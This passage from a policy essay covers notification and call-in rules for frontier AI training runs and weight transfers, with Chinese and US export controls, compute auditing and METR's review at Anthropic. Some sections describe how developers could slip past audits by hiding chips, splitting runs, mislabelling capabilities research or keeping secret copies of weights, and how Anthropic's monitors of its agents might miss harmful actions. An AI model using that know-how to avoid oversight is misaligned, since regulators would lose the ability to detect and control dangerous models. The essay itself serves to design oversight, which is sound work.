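The third item would cover a purchase like Meta's, and perhaps a move like Manus's to Singapore, if the technology was on the list and still in China. The last item works as a call-in power, because it lets the ministry demand registration of a transfer that the other three don't cover.

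In its answers to journalists, in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry distinguishes a transfer from a service. It counts installing a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, but not letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects customers' software to the developer's servers. This is close to a test of who controls the copy. But the ministry also does not count lightweight versions that run on a user's own device as exports, even though these may give the user a smaller set of weights.

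The controls don't cover technology that is already public, and an open-source developer that wants to publish a listed technology would get an automatic licence, so it could file and release at almost the same time. A company that installs its model in its own cloud abroad could also get an automatic licence.

Automatic licences make sense for a government that wants to encourage open-source AI. However, they are a weak safety measure because they give officials information but no time to use it before an irreversible transfer.

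### Licensing weights to a foreign cloud company

Suppose a developer agrees to license the weights of an unpublished model to a cloud company in another country, which will run the model on its own servers and sell access to it. The table shows what the developer would have to do if it were Chinese and the model used a restricted technology, or if it were American and had trained a closed model with more than 10^26 operations.

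| Rule | What the developer files | When | How long it waits | If nobody files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, interim registration | Details of both companies, the country, the technology, its use and the expected price | Before export | The announcement sets no period | The announcement sets no penalty |
| China, once the list is final | A licence application, then the signed contract | Before serious negotiations, then after signing | Up to 30 working days, then up to 15 | Fines or prosecution |
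| US, January 2025 rule (withdrawn) | A licence application, unless an exception applied | Before export | Until the department decided | Penalties under export law |
| US, December 2026 | Nothing under a general rule on weights | – | None, unless the department orders controls on the model | The department can still intervene |

The periods in the second row come from China's existing regulations on technology exports. The developer would need approval in principle before negotiating seriously, and the contract would take effect only once the ministry had issued the licence. Together, the two reviews could take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations between them. The developer would not have to file anything if it kept the model on its own servers in China and the cloud company resold access.

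None of these rules was designed mainly to give a safety authority early warning. Under a rule designed for that purpose, the two companies might sign a letter of intent on Monday 1 March 2027 and file a joint notice the same day. In it, they would describe the model, its training compute and any test results. They would also say where the weights will be stored, who can read them, and whether the cloud company may modify the model or pass it on.

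The authority then has ten working days, until 15 March, to let the transfer proceed or call it in. The developer can't hand over the weights before then. Ten days is twice as long as Britain gives the CMA to consider purchases by designated technology companies, but the CMA can undo a purchase afterwards. The delay should cost less than it would before a training run, since no rented chips are standing idle. If the authority calls the transfer in, the weights stay where they are until it decides, which it must do within a fixed limit of perhaps 40 working days.

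If the companies don't file, the authority should be able to fine them in proportion to their turnover and order the cloud company to stop using the model. The law could also prevent the developer from enforcing payment until it has filed, which would give it a reason to correct an honest mistake. Britain's national security law similarly gives companies a reason to seek late approval for a void purchase.

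A foreign cloud company might ignore the order. The authority should therefore be able to require a contract before the transfer that lets the developer inspect the servers and demand deletion. Even then, nobody could be certain that the company hadn't kept a copy.

### Objections from open-source developers

Open release raises the hardest questions, because the developer has no customer to name and can't recall the weights. Developers who publish their models can object that notification would burden universities and volunteers, and that thousands of people adapt each popular model and publish their own versions.

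A compute threshold would exempt most volunteers, since few could afford a run of 10^25 operations. The rule could apply only to the first release of a model above the threshold and to versions with a lot of further training, so that people who copied or lightly adapted published weights wouldn't have to file. China exempts public technology for similar reasons.

A better objection is that notice achieves nothing if equally capable weights are already available. The January 2025 American rule reflected this point for closed models. For open models, a developer could apply for a notification waiver by showing that its model was no more capable than those already published. It would need to test the model before release, as a careful developer would anyway.

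Many open-source developers also fear, with some reason, that a duty to notify will turn into a duty to ask permission. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Three months later the government proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, but the ministry issuing them could later stop granting them automatically.

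The law can't remove this fear completely, because notice of an irreversible act is of little use unless the authority can delay the act. But the law can limit the delay. If the authority gives no written reasons within ten working days, the developer should be free to publish, much as American companies can usually close a merger once the waiting period ends.

### Objections from trade

Exporters object most to uncertainty. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, said China's list was so broad that its effects would take time to assess, yet companies had to start registering immediately, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said the duty to register could also affect cross-border investments and company sales. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

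Registration itself appears quick so far. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which said that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for both open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the duty began. Two prominent companies aren't a fair sample, however, and smaller ones may wait longer or not realise that they have to register.

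A filing rule can also disrupt trade less than having no rule. When the American government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers everywhere lost models they had just begun to use. A review before release might have delayed those customers, but they wouldn't have built on a model they then lost. A filing rule has this advantage only if the government follows the procedure and doesn't also issue sudden orders.

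Retaliation is harder to prevent. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States might soon respond to China's list with restrictions. A government could reduce this risk by applying the same rule to domestic and foreign transfers, based on what the model can do and how well the recipient protects it. This would also be safer, because a careless domestic company can lose a model's weights as easily as a foreign one.

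Developers will still worry that officials may use a safety filing to protect national champions, and the Manus case gives them reason to. The law could limit the authority to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and let companies appeal to a court. But courts usually defer to governments on national security, so it would be safer to assign the reviews to a body with no responsibility for trade or industrial policy.

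## Finding and calling in unreported training runs and transfers

Companies announce large mergers, but they need not announce training runs, and copying a model's weights leaves little outward trace. A model with 400 billion parameters fills about 800 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer that in 11 minutes. A small team that monitors the news, as the CMA's does, would find most public releases but few secret runs or private transfers, so an authority that wants to call these in needs other sources.

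### Who could tell the authority

| Source | What it would reveal | How soon | What it would miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Who rents or buys large clusters | Often before training | What the customer does with the chips | The records do, but there seems to be no general duty to report them |
| Data-centre and power records | Where large clusters are | Months or years before training | Individual runs | Yes, for other purposes |
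| Staff | Plans, hidden runs and copies of weights | Possibly before training | Anything only a few loyal people know | Partly, through whistleblower protection in California and the EU's reporting tool |
| Outside auditors and evaluators | Runs and models in the developer's own records | During training, if they have continuous access | Withheld records and chips elsewhere | Mostly by invitation; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
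| Released models | What a finished model can do | After release | Models that stay inside the company | Yes |
| EU scientific panel | Models that its experts think pose systemic risk | Mostly after release | Models the experts know nothing about | Only in EU law |

Cloud companies could often give the earliest warning, because developers rent much of their computing. For that reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing power the five largest developers use, distinguishes this from how much they own. A rule could require cloud companies to report any customer that reserved 10,000 advanced chips for a month, which is just enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip). In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large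 models, but the plan rested partly on an executive order that President Trump rescinded a year later.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer is using them to train a model or to answer users' questions. It also knows nothing about a developer's own data centres. Chip makers' sales records would help with those, though not with Google's, because Google designs its own chips.

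Power records are better for finding data centres than training runs. A cluster of 20,000 chips can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. It draws 28 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A grid company would know about a new connection of that size long before anyone switched on the chips. But on a one-gigawatt site, the same run would use less than 3 per cent of the power, and the chips would draw a similar amount if they were serving customers instead of training.

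Employees could reveal much more if the law protected them when they reported a run or transfer. California protects safety staff who disclose a breach of the law or a serious danger. Where developers have no duty to report training runs, an unreported run isn't a breach, so to be protected an employee would have to show that the run posed a serious danger. A voluntary regime should therefore protect anyone who tells the authority about a large run or transfer, whether or not the developer had to notify it.

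Fewer employees may know about each training run as AI does more of the work. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, and about 30,000 AI agents were active at once on one internal platform, according to a Korean summary of the company's figures (박, 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*).

Testing released models comes too late to affect training, and it misses anything developers don't release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. The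 EU's scientific panel, whose alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model, has a similar weakness, because it needs a reason before it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

An authority should also read companies' filings for investors, whom a company can't safely mislead, although a company needn't tell shareholders about every training run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

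The recipient is often the best lead for finding an unreported transfer of weights. A cloud company that sells access to a model has to advertise it, and licence fees appear in a company's accounts. Wollmann similarly used company accounts to work out merger prices that companies hadn't published. A free copy sent to an affiliate for internal use would involve neither advertising nor fees, so these methods would miss it.

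### Auditing the computers

A developer's own records would reveal more than any outside source, if someone checked them. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) proposes a way to verify it.

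Each company would log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For a job that runs an existing model, the log would record which model, how much text it processed, and whether the results feed into training. Staff and AI classifiers would then separate the work that makes models more capable from other work, and estimate how many chips were idle.

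The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, which would include any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, the company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers.

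The scheme is designed to verify that companies are slowing down, but its log would also suit a notification rule. An auditor could search the log for any group of linked research jobs that had used more than 3.5 million chip-hours, about half of what a run of 10^25 FLOP needs, and compare the results with the notices on file. Because the log records which jobs started which, the auditor could also detect a run that a developer had split into pieces.

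Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat that a compulsory slowdown would create. They believe additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be enough to detect a large shift of compute into research, but not to find every reportable run. A developer with 500,000 chips that could hide 6 per cent of their work would have the equivalent of 30,000 chips to train on in secret. Those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten days and 10^26 in just over three months.

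Dean and Larsen worry most about attacks such as using another company's computers and labeling capabilities research as something else. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without their knowledge. As a partial remedy, Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement carries more liability. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail. A duty to notify would create less pressure to cheat than a slowdown would.

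Developers could use hidden chips to evade almost any rule about training. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides an audit into two tasks: checking that the visible chips are doing what the company claims, and checking that it has no others. Even a rule that only required approval before each training run would need both checks. Supplier records are most useful for the second. If cloud companies report renting 100,000 chips to a developer whose log covers only 80,000, the authority can ask about the other 20,000.

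*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 post by David (in Somerville), says technical tools for verifying what chips are doing aren't ready to deploy. The post concerns a treaty between rival countries, which for now would have to rely on means such as inspectors and satellites. A national authority has an easier job because it can demand records and punish people who falsify them.

Anthropic has begun publishing some figures of this kind. In one week of July 2026, it used 6 per cent of its AI research compute for safety. In August, its monitoring systems covered all of its agents' actions and blocked 0.002 per cent of them, and staff reviewed about 50 cases a week. Although the systems checked every action, they may not have detected every harmful one. 박 notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour, and to rerun the compute classification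 on a random sample. Even then, an authority couldn't tell from such percentages that a particular run was under way.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best test so far of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer took place between August and October 2026, when Anthropic invited METR, which tests AI models, to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Previously, the public had learned about AI and its risks mainly from the companies themselves (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

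Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on internal models, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them forecasts of how a future model would perform, which is close to what a notification authority would want to know.

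METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments.

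Readers can't easily settle that dispute because much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

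Another comparison shows why an authority needs to read the originals. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it left out that the speed-up was close to two and may have exceeded it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

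METR has been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and too poorly framed to provide much evidence about risk.

But none of this was a search for hidden models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. It therefore couldn't have ruled out a training run that nobody mentioned. Anthropic could also have declined to invite anyone. The company plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have, and expects them to report incidents. These evaluators would be much more useful for detecting unreported runs if they also had a duty to tell the authority about them.

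METR's visit took a little over half a person-year, so an authority would need only about six staff to repeat it annually at ten developers. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding them. METR already gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and has piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which suggests that few organisations do this work.

### Calling in a run or a transfer

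Detection is only useful if the authority can act on what it learns. A call-in power for AI could work as follows. The time limits below are suggestions, mostly adapted from British merger and national security law.

1. A small committee decides whether it has reasonable grounds to suspect an unreported run or transfer that could create one of the dangers named in the law. This standard should be low, because the committee is deciding only whether to look. Staff can ask the developer a few informal questions first, which would weed out many pointless cases.
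2. The authority sends compulsory questions. The developer has two working days to identify the model, its compute so far, the location of its weights and everyone who can copy them, and two weeks to answer the rest. Cloud companies, recipients of weights and outside evaluators must also answer, whatever their contracts say about confidentiality.
3. The authority has 30 working days to clear the case or open an in-depth review. This clock starts when it learns the material facts, and stops while any compulsory answer is overdue. The power to call in the act expires after five years, unless the developer broke a duty to notify.
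4. With the questions comes an interim order. The developer may not release the model, transfer its weights or make new copies outside its existing systems. It must also preserve logs, test results and saved versions of the model.
5. The authority clears the case, attaches conditions, or prohibits the run, release or transfer. If someone else already has the weights, it can order them to delete every copy. The developer can appeal to a court, and a clearance binds the authority unless the developer misled it.

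Suppose a cloud company reports on Monday 7 June 2027 that a developer has been using 20,000 chips since 3 May, and the authority has received no notice of a training run. By Wednesday, the developer confirms that it is training a model and expects to finish on 1 August. The run has already used about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The authority's 30 working days, counted from the cloud company's report, end on 19 July, so it can decide before the model is finished. If the clock had started with the run, 25 of the 30 working days would have passed before the authority knew about it.

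The order in this example lets training continue. Stopping it would leave chips idle at a cost of almost $1 million a day, or about $40 million over the six weeks, and a half-trained model on a secure server is unlikely to hurt anyone. The authority should stop the run only if it has a specific reason, such as poor security or signs that the model is already dangerous. It may need to restrict internal use sooner, because the developer could use an early version in its own research.

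The authority should test the model before deciding whether anyone should delete it, and ban deletion until then. The weights are the main evidence of what the developer built. Deleting every copy would remove the danger, but the developer could keep a hidden copy while claiming to have destroyed them all.

Existing arrangements most obviously lack the information power in step 2. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions as a condition of access. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment. That would work once, but an authority that has to read such documents regularly needs a standing power to demand them. It can read trade secrets and still leave them out of its published decisions.

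### When a company keeps its gain

A call-in can deter a company only by threatening gains that the authority can still take away. The filing condition given earlier for mergers assumes that a company loses its whole gain if the authority catches it and blocks the deal. That assumption is roughly right for a training run caught early, but it is wrong for published weights, because the developer keeps the users and attention that the release brought, and anyone who downloaded the model can keep using it.

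Take a company that expects to gain B from publishing a model. If it files, it expects (1 − r)B − c, as before, where r is the chance that review blocks the release and c is the cost of filing. If it doesn't file, it gets B whatever happens. Discovery, which has probability d, costs it only the burden of the call-in, k, and any fine, F. Its average result is B − d(k + F), so it files only if

d > (rB + c) / (k + F)

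The bottom of the fraction no longer includes rB, because a block that comes too late takes nothing away. The table uses the figures for the smaller harmful deal, where B is 60 million, r is 0.5, c is 2 million and k is 20 million.

| If the authority blocks the act after finding it | Company files, with no fine, once d passes | Company files, with a fine of 100, once d passes |
|---|---|---|
| Company loses the whole gain | 64% | 21% |
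| Company keeps half the gain | 91% | 24% |
| Company keeps the whole gain | 160% | 27% |

Without a fine, the detection rate needed to make a company with a harmful release file would be 160 per cent, which is impossible, so the company would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. Companies with harmless releases would still file once the detection rate passed 10 per cent, as they would with mergers.

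The fine provides nearly all the incentive to file here, and the size it needs to be depends on how visible the act is. A public release is certain to be detected, so a fine of just over 12 million would make this company file. A private transfer is much harder to find, and if the authority discovered only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 300 million, or five times the gain. If the gain were ten times larger and the law capped the fine at 100 million, the chance of detection needed to make the company file would be 252 per cent, so it wouldn't file even a public release.

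For these reasons, a call-in power on its own suits training runs better than releases. If an authority finds an unreported run, it can still lock up the weights, and the company knows this when it decides whether to file. Once a model has been released, the authority can punish the company but can't protect anyone from the model. The formula also includes only the company's gain, not the harm to others. If a release could help someone make a biological weapon, a fine that persuaded nine companies in ten to file would still leave the tenth able to cause irreversible harm.

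Training runs are only partly reversible, though, and become less so once the developer starts using the model. If a developer uses an unreported model for three months to improve its algorithms, locking up the model doesn't remove those improvements, so the company keeps part of its gain, as in the middle row. With Claude already leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, an authority that relies on call-ins has to find such models within weeks of their first internal use.

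### Objections to a search

So few companies can train a frontier model that officials could sensibly start by telephoning each of them every month. They would still need to search for unreported runs, because computing power is spread more widely than the number of leading developers suggests. OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves other purposes, but a newcomer could rent enough of it for a large run without being on the officials' call list. The leading developers' share may grow, which would make the monthly calls more useful.

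Reputation gives developers another reason to be open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports but found that the August one disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to reveal. Companies that sell to banks and governments have much more to lose from a scandal than little-known developers do. In the filing condition, a loss of reputation works like an additional fine, but it has to be large. For the release in the table, with a detection rate of 30 per cent and no legal fine, the company would need to expect a reputational loss of about 87 million, nearly one and a half times its gain.

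Developers also deal with governments repeatedly, seeking contracts, export licences and quick answers about the next model, so they could lose goodwill for years by hiding one run. This should deter an established company from hiding routine runs, but it will matter less to a company that is running out of money or expects a single model to put it far ahead of everyone else. Companies also need to benefit from cooperating. If officials impose sudden restrictions on companies that were open with them, as Anthropic's customers might fear after the ban on Fable 5, other companies will disclose less.

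Confidentiality is a more serious problem. An authority that knew every frontier developer's plans would be an obvious target for spies, and a leak could speed up the developers the authority was worried about. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. The authority can reduce the risk by asking for little in the first notice, reading sensitive records on the developer's premises and making leaks a crime. It will still hold some secrets, so the case for collecting them depends on whether officials use them to decide which runs to examine.

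Finally, developers might train abroad. A government can apply its rule to any developer that sells models in the country, wherever it trains them, but the rule wouldn't cover a foreign company that kept its model for internal use. A related worry is that slowing American developers would give China the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They are defending a slowdown, whereas a duty to notify would hardly slow development at all.

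Filing a notice costs far less than moving a data centre, so few companies would leave just to avoid filing. Some might leave to avoid interim orders, particularly if the authority used them often or let them run for months. A developer that left would probably still rent from one of a few large cloud companies, so a government could ask the ones based in its own country to report large reservations in their foreign data centres as well.
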